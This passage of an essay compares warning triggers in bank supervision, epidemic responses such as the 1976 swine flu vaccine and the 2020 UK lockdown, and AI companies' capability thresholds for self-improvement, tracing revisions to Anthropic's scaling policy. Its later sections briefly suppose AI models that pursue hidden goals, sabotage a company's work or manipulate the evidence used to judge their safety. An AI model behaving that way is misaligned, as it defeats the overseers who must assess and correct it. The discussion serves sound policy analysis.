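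The FDIC has moved towards such a combination since the failure of Signature Bank, which collapsed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC first criticised Signature's planning for a cash shortage in 2018. The bank never fixed the problem, but the FDIC took enforcement action only on the day before it failed. Since August 2023, examiners have had to consider enforcement whenever a serious criticism is still open after one examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to proceed. Under that rule, they would have had to consider action against Signature as early as 2019. The trigger is the age of an unsolved problem, so it can work for kinds of risk that nobody listed in advance. But it applies only after an examiner has noticed a problem, and examiners can still choose to wait if they justify the decision.

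Any of these rules can fail if the supervised company controls the measurement that triggers it. In April 2022 Silicon Valley Bank was over its own limit for interest-rate risk. Its managers changed the assumptions in its risk model about how long depositors would stay, which removed the breach on paper without changing the actual risk. Someone outside management has to be able to check such a risk model, and some people would give that job at AI companies to resident supervisors like those at large banks.

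## The record of early and late action in epidemics

An epidemic can fill hospitals within weeks of the first clear signs, whereas bank supervisors often had more than a year's warning that a bank was in trouble. Health officials therefore often have to decide while they know very little. The United States acted too early in 1976, against a flu pandemic that never came, and many governments acted too late against Covid-19 in 2020.

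### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. He had swine flu, a virus related to the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Few people under 50 were likely to have any immunity to it. Tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, but by early March health officials had found no other human outbreak anywhere.

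*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), an inquiry written for the next health secretary, describes the 10 March 1976 meeting of the expert committee that advised the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC). Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a number at the meeting. They agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him.

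The CDC's director, David Sencer, wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and asked for a "go or no go" decision within two weeks. The decision to make the vaccine did have to be made by then, because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they would grow it. But vaccination could not start for months, so the decision to vaccinate people could have waited. Sencer combined the two decisions, and on 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

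CDC staff had a serious argument against storing the vaccine. Immunity takes two weeks to develop and a national campaign would take two to three months, while air travel might spread the flu across the country in less than two months. But they assumed that clinics would have to recruit and train many new workers and would close on Sundays. Some sceptical state officials later said they could have vaccinated everyone within about two months of a new outbreak. Alexander also argued that there had been a longer warning before the worst wave in 1918, so a vaccine given during a first wave could still weaken later ones.

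Waiting would also have let the government learn from the southern hemisphere's flu season, which falls in the middle of the year and passed in 1976 without a swine flu epidemic. Meanwhile the American programme fell behind schedule. Trials showed that a single dose worked poorly in children, and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. By the time vaccination began on 1 October, seven months had passed without another outbreak, but the government had no rule for acting on that evidence.

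In eleven weeks, more than 40 million people received the swine flu vaccine. Only one case of swine flu that autumn had no direct link to pigs. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal paralysis, in vaccinated people. Vaccination raised the risk about elevenfold, to roughly one case per 105,000 people and one death per 2 million. For 40 million people, that comes to about 380 cases and 20 deaths. The government had continued the programme through nine months without an epidemic, and suspended it on 16 December because of this side effect.

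The suspension created a new risk because manufacturers had combined the vaccine for older people with one against Victoria flu, the strain then in circulation. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977, the combined vaccine was still on hold, and the new health secretary did not release it until February.

In *Reflections*, the inquiry's closing chapter, Neustadt and Fineberg say officials should have separated making the vaccine from giving it. Sencer could have made vaccination depend on an automatic trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. The precaution would then have had two stages, with a real stopping point between them. Officials did review the programme in June and July, but they had never written down the assumptions behind it. As long as the advisers said a pandemic was still possible, Ford had no grounds for changing course.

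The original decision could have been right even though no pandemic followed. Suppose there was a 10% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people, and vaccinating everyone beforehand would prevent half of those deaths. Vaccination would save 5,000 lives on average, while the side effect would kill about 100 of the 200 million people vaccinated. Yet nine times out of ten there would be no pandemic, and the programme would look like a mistake.

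Now suppose that vaccinating only after a second outbreak would prevent a third of the deaths instead of half. With a 10% chance of a pandemic, vaccinating in advance still saves about 1,700 more lives on average, but it stops being better once the chance falls below about 0.6%. Nobody knew about the side effect in October, but by then the chance of a pandemic might well have been that low. On these figures, the mistake was to make a final decision in March, when officials could have made a better one in the autumn.

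### What a week's delay costs

Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially, so each week of delay multiplies their number. On 20 March 2020 the British government's modelling group, SPI-M-O, estimated in its *Consensus view on Covid-19* that intensive-care cases were doubling every three to five days. It warned that new measures would take two to three weeks to affect admissions.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | In two weeks | In three weeks |
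|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 25 times | 128 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 11 times | 38 times |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 7 times | 18 times |
| 7 days | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |

If nothing else slowed the virus, admissions could grow 7- to 128-fold before a new measure had any visible effect, so the government had to act while the wards were still nearly empty. SPI-M-O thought London would very likely run out of intensive-care beds by the end of the month even if ministers acted that day.

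Delay can also prolong the precaution. Suppose infections double every four days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. A government that waits a week starts with 3.4 times as many infections, and needs an extra three and a half weeks of lockdown to bring them down to the same level. Waiting gains it one week of normal life. A council that waits a year to order its barrier keeps its money for that year, but a government that will have to act against a growing epidemic anyway may save nothing by waiting.

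### The British lockdown of March 2020

The British government advised people to avoid contact with others on 16 March 2020 and ordered a lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported that the lockdown should have come a week earlier. According to its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020, a reduction that the full report gives as 48%.

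The estimate comes from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, which compared a lockdown on 16 March with the real one on 23 March. In this kind of modelling, researchers fit a simulated epidemic to the recorded one, then change the lockdown date and rerun the simulation. The rest of the simulated epidemic follows from the model's assumptions.

The number of deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented depends heavily on the growth rate. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March at 3.7 to 4.2 days. By a rough calculation, if infections had kept growing at that rate until the lockdown, acting a week earlier would have prevented around 70% of the deaths. A 48% reduction corresponds to a doubling time of about seven days. The advice of 16 March and people already staying at home probably explain the difference, since both would have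 slowed the virus before the lockdown began.

The statistics regulator objected to the wording of the inquiry's executive summary, which said modelling had "established" the reduction. In the inquiry's reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah notes that the regulator was not questioning the conclusion about timing. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson went further and argued that the inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

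The estimate also depends on the cut-off date, because people who escaped infection in spring could still catch the virus in autumn. Some of the 23,000 deaths might therefore have been postponed, although others would have been avoided for good once vaccines arrived. An earlier lockdown would almost certainly have meant fewer deaths that spring, because fewer people would have been infected when it began, but how many fewer is much less certain.

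The inquiry also found that earlier advice and voluntary measures might have made a lockdown unnecessary, according to BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. This finding is harder to test because it depends on how people would have responded to advice when hardly anyone around them was ill.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March, or if a pandemic had come in 1976. Successful early action also tends to remove the evidence that it was needed. If Britain had acted in February and few people had died, critics could reasonably have asked whether the virus was ever dangerous.

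Repeated decisions are somewhat more informative than a single one. By autumn 2020 governments knew how quickly the virus could spread, yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that several again acted late, so ignorance can't fully explain the delays. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly that autumn, and its cases grew more gradually.

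### Switching restrictions on and off

On 5 March, more than two weeks before the lockdown, British advisers considered a paper on triggers, Imperial College's *Timing & local triggering of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs)* (2020). On 16 March, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) set out a full rule. The government would close schools and impose social distancing whenever the weekly number of new Covid-19 patients in intensive care exceeded an "on" trigger, and lift these measures when the number fell below a lower "off" trigger. Sick people and their households would stay at home throughout.

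Ferguson and colleagues used intensive-care cases as the indicator because hospitals were most likely to test their sickest patients. They simulated two years of the epidemic in Great Britain for a range of triggers. The figures below assume that each infected person would infect 2.4 others if nothing slowed the virus, and that the "off" trigger is a quarter of the "on" trigger.

| New intensive-care cases per week that trigger restrictions | Deaths over two years | Peak intensive-care beds needed | Share of time under restrictions |
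|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8,700 | 1,200 | 78% |
| 100 | 13,000 | 1,800 | 77% |
| 200 | 24,000 | 3,200 | 74% |
| 400 | 39,000 | 4,900 | 71% |

With no restrictions, the model projected 510,000 deaths. Raising the trigger from 60 to 400 cases would more than quadruple deaths but cut the time under restrictions only from 78% to 71%. A higher trigger lets the epidemic get bigger before each lockdown, but the government still has to keep infections from growing in the long run, which takes about as much restriction when infections are high as when they are low. These simulated results depend on people complying with repeated lockdowns.

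Britain had about 5,000 intensive-care beds available for a surge. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that the government had to act before admissions passed 200 a week, in case the virus spread faster than expected and because new measures take two to three weeks to show up in hospital figures.

Acting later can work better if the restrictions can last only a limited time. In the model, a single three-month period of distancing and home quarantine cut peak demand for beds by 33% with an early trigger and by 51% with a much later one. If a lockdown ends while most people are still susceptible, the virus spreads again. The case for a low trigger therefore depends on the government being able to repeat the restrictions until a vaccine arrives. The UK inquiry found that none of the country's four governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it.

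### Austin's alert system

Austin, Texas, adopted a staged version of this idea in May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, describe how they chose its triggers. They used the seven-day average of daily Covid-19 admissions to local hospitals, because case counts rose and fell with the amount of testing and data on deaths came about three weeks too late to be useful.

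The system had four stages, from light precautions to an order to stay at home. Yang and colleagues assumed that a day in each stage did ten times as much harm to society as a day in the stage below. They searched for the triggers that minimised the total harm from restrictions while keeping at least a 95% chance that the area's 331 intensive-care beds for Covid-19 patients would be enough. The tenfold ratio is a judgment, and a different ratio could produce different triggers.

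The search set the triggers for the three stricter stages at 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day. Yang and colleagues tested these triggers on 300 new simulations of the year starting in October 2020 and compared them with other rules.

| Rule | Indicator | Median days in lockdown | Chance of running out of intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, four stages | Hospital admissions | 14 | 2.7% |
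| Austin, two stages | Hospital admissions | 65 | 1.7% |
| France's thresholds | Share of intensive-care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Harvard's thresholds | New cases | 42 | 0% |

The rule based on France's thresholds did worse than Austin's four-stage rule on both counts. Beds fill up some time after admissions start to rise, so the French rule probably started the lockdown too late to protect the hospitals, and the lockdown had to last longer. Like capital ratios at failing banks, bed occupancy measured damage that was already well advanced. Austin's intermediate stages also helped by slowing the virus enough to make a long lockdown less likely.

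The winter was worse than in most of the simulations. In October 2020 the hospitals cut their estimate of available beds from 331 to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The modellers recommended lower triggers. City leaders waited to announce the change until admissions began to rise, because they feared that moving the triggers without an obvious reason would weaken public trust. Austin entered the strictest stage on 23 December and stayed there for 48 days. Demand for intensive care peaked on 12 January at just under 200 beds.

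By late March 2021, Austin's county had reported 73 Covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole and 120 in Houston's county. The Austin area also spent fewer days under state-ordered restrictions that winter than any other part of Texas. This is encouraging, but the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in age, income or behaviour, and the people who designed and ran the system also wrote the study. The triggers depended on an accurate estimate of hospital capacity. If the city had kept its original triggers after the hospitals lost 131 beds, it would have risked acting too late.

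*Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, an earlier study of Austin, warned that hospital triggers could also set off an unnecessary lockdown if an outbreak occurred in a group with many close contacts, such as nursing home residents.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017, after an Ebola epidemic had killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds. Investors received high interest, but an outbreak that met certain conditions would trigger the transfer of some or all of their money to poor countries that needed help. Separate contracts with insurers raised the maximum cover to $425 million.

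The bonds could pay out for Ebola only if at least 20 people had died in each of two countries. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people there but only a few in neighbouring Uganda, so the bonds paid nothing. The Center for Global Development points out that poor countries may also fail to record some deaths, so a death count is a weak indicator in the places the bonds were meant to help.

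The World Bank had also set aside donations that a committee could release at its discretion. This fund paid $61.4 million towards the response to two Ebola outbreaks in Congo, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020).

For a coronavirus, the World Bank's pandemic trigger required at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak, at least 250 deaths in the countries that counted towards the total, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, and exponential growth in cases. An outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks. Gulf Times' *Deadly virus fails to trigger World Bank's pandemic* reported that on 9 April 2020, after more than 100,000 deaths worldwide, the independent firm that judged the conditions ruled that Covid-19 had not met the growth requirement.

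A week later the firm found that the outbreak had met every condition. The World Bank allocated $195.84 million to 64 countries on 27 April, and all of it had reached them by the end of September. In its defence, the World Bank says that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the trigger fired. The money therefore came earlier in their outbreaks than the global death toll suggests, though reported cases are an unreliable measure where few people get tested.

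Alloway (2020), in *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, quotes Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, who argued that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payout less likely. Investors wanted a long run of interest payments, and an earlier trigger would have made the bonds riskier and more expensive for donors. A manager at the insurer Munich Re replied that the high premiums reflected the risk of a new kind of product. Both can be right, since the price may have been fair for insurance against a rare disaster, but the World Bank had promoted the bonds as a way to stop outbreaks early. The bank did not renew them when they matured in July 2020.

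### The World Health Organization's emergency levels

Under the International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten to spread disease to other countries, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The definition sets no number of cases or deaths that triggers a declaration, so the director-general decides after hearing from a committee of experts.

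This discretion has produced both slow and fast decisions. The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in Congo in July 2019, almost a year after the outbreak began, and its committee had advised against a declaration three times before then. It declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, when fewer than 100 cases had been confirmed outside China. Britain locked down 53 days later. The declaration was early enough to be useful, but its recommendations were not binding, and many governments did little until after 11 March, when the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term with no legal force under the regulations.

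In 2024 the WHO's member states added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected the changes. It applies when an infectious disease that already counts as an international emergency is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

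The WHO can declare a pandemic emergency, its new alert level, before the worst harm occurs, so the declaration could prompt governments to prepare sooner than the informal use of "pandemic" did in 2020. But it can't come before the ordinary emergency declaration, which was already early for Covid-19, and each government still decides whether to close its schools.

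## Written thresholds for AI self-improvement and their revisions

Several AI companies have promised in writing to strengthen their precautions when their models reach stated abilities. These promises resemble the capital bands in bank regulation and the stages of Austin's alert system. A large difference is that an AI company usually writes the rule, tests the model, decides whether it has reached the threshold and pays for the precautions.

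### If-then commitments

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes if-then commitments. If a model has a certain ability, called a tripwire, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it delays releasing or developing the model if they are not ready. For example, a company might promise that once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will release it only with safeguards that prevent users from getting that help.

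People who disagree about when, or whether, AI will gain a dangerous ability can agree on such a promise. Someone who expects the ability next year expects strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the company to pay for little more than testing. The company also keeps some option value, because it can put off the most disruptive safeguards until a model needs them.

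The company still can't put off all the work. Suppose a security upgrade takes eighteen months and the dangerous ability arrives in twelve. Under the delay clause, the company loses six months of sales instead of leaving the public exposed to a poorly protected model for that time. Because the company loses money when its own forecast is wrong, it has a reason to start early.

Karnofsky proposes several criteria for choosing which AI abilities to use as tripwires. The ability should be one that might appear fairly soon, and there should be a plausible account of how it leads to harm. It should carry at least a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards it requires should be hard to put in place, because a company can adopt easy ones as soon as the risk seems at all likely.

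The description of the tripwire should also help researchers design a "limit eval", the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run in practice. Most tests are much easier than the task that causes concern. A model that fails a chemistry quiz is unlikely to be a good adviser to a weapon-maker, but one that passes may or may not be. Once models improve enough to pass the easy tests, those tests no longer help show whether the models are dangerous. In a limit eval, an amateur might use the model's help to attempt a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. If the amateur succeeds, no practical test could then show that the model is safe, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should arguably act as if the danger may well be real.

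Karnofsky's tripwire for self-improvement has two parts: AI that can do all the work of the main research teams at a leading AI company for a similar total cost, and AI that by any means makes AI progress dramatically faster than it was in 2022–2024. In 2024 the leading teams probably had no more than a few hundred researchers and engineers each, and a model that could do their work might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands more. Other dangerous abilities could then follow quickly, so a company would have to prepare for many risks at once. It would need security that can resist state-backed thieves and a plan for detecting models that pursue goals of their own.

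Karnofsky presents these tripwires as educated guesses for others to refine, and argues that companies should not wait for thorough analysis before making commitments, since they are not waiting for it before building more powerful models. Karnofsky also discloses being married to Anthropic's president and having a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through the marriage.

### The thresholds at three companies

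Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has the same two-part structure. Anthropic will consider its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the normal rate. The new rate must be double what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
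- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice the rate" means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, which together give a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain in one year would be roughly 81-fold (9 × 9).

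| | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | 3-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold |
| Doubled pace | 9-fold | 81-fold | 6,561-fold |

If computing power still only triples in a year, this requires algorithmic progress to triple its speed, making algorithms 27 times as efficient in one year instead of three. If algorithmic progress only doubled its speed, the total gain from computing power and algorithms would be 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal overall pace. Anthropic also points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

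Once models meet the threshold, Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on security. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It will test its models' behaviour systematically, and aims to become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will publish a report on its progress and submit it to outside review, but these measures do not include a pause.

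Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. Anthropic says a developer should show that neither state-backed thieves nor malicious insiders, including its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Much of the evidence may by then come from AI systems capable of manipulating it, so Anthropic recommends very high standards of proof. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations unless other developers do.

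OpenAI set two thresholds for self-improvement, High and Critical, in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have helped each of them in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

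One criticism of the Critical level is that it is triggered too late. Three months at five times the 2024 pace produce fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, so by the time OpenAI was sure of the speed-up, it would already have the models the halt is meant to prevent. The other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, might be met sooner, but such a system is itself a large part of the danger. In the flood example, OpenAI has put the Critical trigger at about the danger line instead of below it. High gives an earlier warning but calls only for better security.

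The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically, and the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost. Both levels call for stronger protection against theft and a review of the case for safety before wide use, including inside Google. OpenAI judged GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be below all the self-improvement levels in its framework, and Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below both of its own that November.

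### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The first called for stronger safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy itself, acquire resources and adapt without human help. It also called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level.

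In October 2024 Anthropic demoted autonomous replication to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. It said it had chosen the original trigger to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It had since concluded that models with this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not need the stronger safeguards.

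The same revision removed the sixfold buffer, on the grounds that nobody could yet measure the distance to a threshold so precisely. Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, so the margin was partly fictional. A margin was still needed, because if models improved ninefold a year, a sixfold margin would last about ten months, and at the doubled pace it would last less than five.

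Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. It argued that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

The 2024 version introduced a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, and in March 2025 Anthropic split it in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up progress. At the lower level, Anthropic would have to identify the main ways a model with harmful goals could do damage and explain how it had dealt with them.

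In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached that level. That promise was a sensible response to an unreliable indicator, because writing an unnecessary report does far less harm than discovering too late that a model is dangerous.

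Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the whole policy. The current version's self-improvement threshold has no entry-level stage, although a separate threshold covers models that could sabotage a company's work. Anthropic now reports on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic has since redefined the remaining threshold twice. Version 3.0 referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate at which AI abilities improve.

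The July revision dealt with a harder case, in which AI tools only offset a slowdown. Progress without AI tools might slow from ninefold to threefold a year, perhaps because computing power was growing more slowly, and AI tools might bring it back to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since each year would bring two years' worth of threefold progress (3 × 3 = 9), but the overall pace would be the same as before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue instead of accelerating.

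That is a reasonable definition of the start of runaway self-improvement. But if AI systems did most of the research, people could lose track of what the systems were doing even if research went no faster than before. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Promises that depend on competitors

The most important change in version 3.0 was that Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause. Earlier versions had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

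Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

The defence depends on how competitors respond. Suppose three companies each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe this year. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total risk falls from about 3% to 2%. But if its customers and staff move to the other two, and their faster growth raises each one's risk to 1.5%, the total stays at about 3%. Anthropic gives no estimate of how large this effect would be.

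Anthropic has replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that has crossed the self-improvement threshold.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
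| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

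None of these commits Anthropic to a delay if it is in a close race with even one careless competitor, the situation that worries it most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

Both promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about competitors' unreleased models and safeguards, and Anthropic concedes that it will often not know enough to tell whether either promise applies. Without that evidence, the default is to continue development. A stricter policy would reverse the burden of proof, making delay the default unless Anthropic could show that a careless competitor was close behind.

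The policy makes the competitive argument somewhat harder to use. If Anthropic judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies on competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of the competition. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and one designated officer can approve it.

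### The declaration of November 2026

Anthropic's public position on the threshold changed quickly in autumn 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk from automated AI research as low. The model was well below the company's human researchers and engineers, and its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. Ten weeks later, Anthropic declared the threshold met.

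The declaration appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November. The filing offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), a newsletter article by a writer and a bot, compared this filing with the two before it.

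| Date | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators show progress speeding up, but by less than a factor of two |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 is in line with current trends |
| 26 October | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| 2 November | It has missed one in this way before, and may "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold, though this is uncertain |
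| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The last two entries are consistent. The system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing is about the direction of Anthropic's research, and the policy allows the company to declare a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But a reader who saw only the system card would have missed the more important judgment, which was in the filing. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the card's treatment of the subject under a heading that accused Anthropic of gaslighting its readers.

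A trigger that can fire on a forecast has a clear advantage for AI self-improvement, because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators. The Environment Agency acted on a new forecast when it moved its deadlines on the Thames, before the tide gauges could show a change.

The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. The agency used national climate projections that anyone can read, but Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner and Beacon Bot add that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't discuss because of Anthropic's redactions.

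Even past acceleration is hard to judge. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In Anthropic's example, that factor would give a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold gain, and probably no measurement could tell the two apart.

Little changed in the first two days after the declaration. By 12 November, Zinner and Beacon Bot had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and in the filing Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications. Some of the planned measures were already under way, since Anthropic had reported launching its ambitious security projects in April. The policy did not require Anthropic to stop training models or postpone the sale of shares.

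The declaration could have more effect later. Anthropic must get outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and the report's public version omits important information. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater self-improvement risks than any it has already analysed publicly. Its promise to delay while in the lead covers models that it "will imminently develop", so the declaration might satisfy half of the condition for delaying. The other half requires clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

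Anthropic also wants its models to be capable of self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as making self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic will not slow down alone. An AI company may profit when its models cross a capability threshold, whereas a town does not want the sea to reach its trigger level.

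### Learning or moving the goalposts

These revisions can be read as Anthropic learning. Its first trigger was a placeholder, its buffer relied on measurements that nobody could make, and productivity does differ from progress. Anthropic published each version with a list of changes and disclosed where it had fallen short of its own rules. It also added requirements, including outside reviewers whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. Karnofsky had expected companies to revise their thresholds in this way.

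The less favourable reading is that Anthropic loosened its policy as its models approached the thresholds. Most of the revised dates for the Thames called for an earlier start, whereas Anthropic's changes more often relaxed a requirement or narrowed a definition. Anthropic demoted one trigger, removed the buffer, tested less often, ended the unconditional pause and excluded a case in which AI had doubled the rate of progress. That exclusion took effect on 8 July 2026. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking it had not.

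The timing of the revision doesn't reveal the motive for it. A threshold that seemed clear when models were far from it will raise questions that are hard to answer once a model gets close, so an honest company would also revise it then. In November, Anthropic declared that the narrower threshold had been met, which a company determined to avoid crossing it could have delayed.

By then, however, the declaration committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under the old policy. If the unconditional promise had still applied, Anthropic might have had to stop training until it could show that its safeguards were adequate. The change to the consequences therefore mattered more than the changes to the definition. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would have done little good, but the original promise was valuable because it did not depend on what Anthropic judged at the time.

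Future revisions would be easier to trust if someone outside Anthropic had to approve them. At present, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Outside approval would make it harder for the company to eliminate a breach by redefining it, as Silicon Valley Bank's managers did. Anthropic itself thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough.

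### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks that includes the capability thresholds they use. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with a $58 billion share sale. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

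Anthropic handles such legal duties in separate compliance documents, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy would not necessarily violate California law. Securities law may have more effect on what the company discloses. Investors can sue if a prospectus is misleading, which might explain why the declaration appeared in a prospectus.

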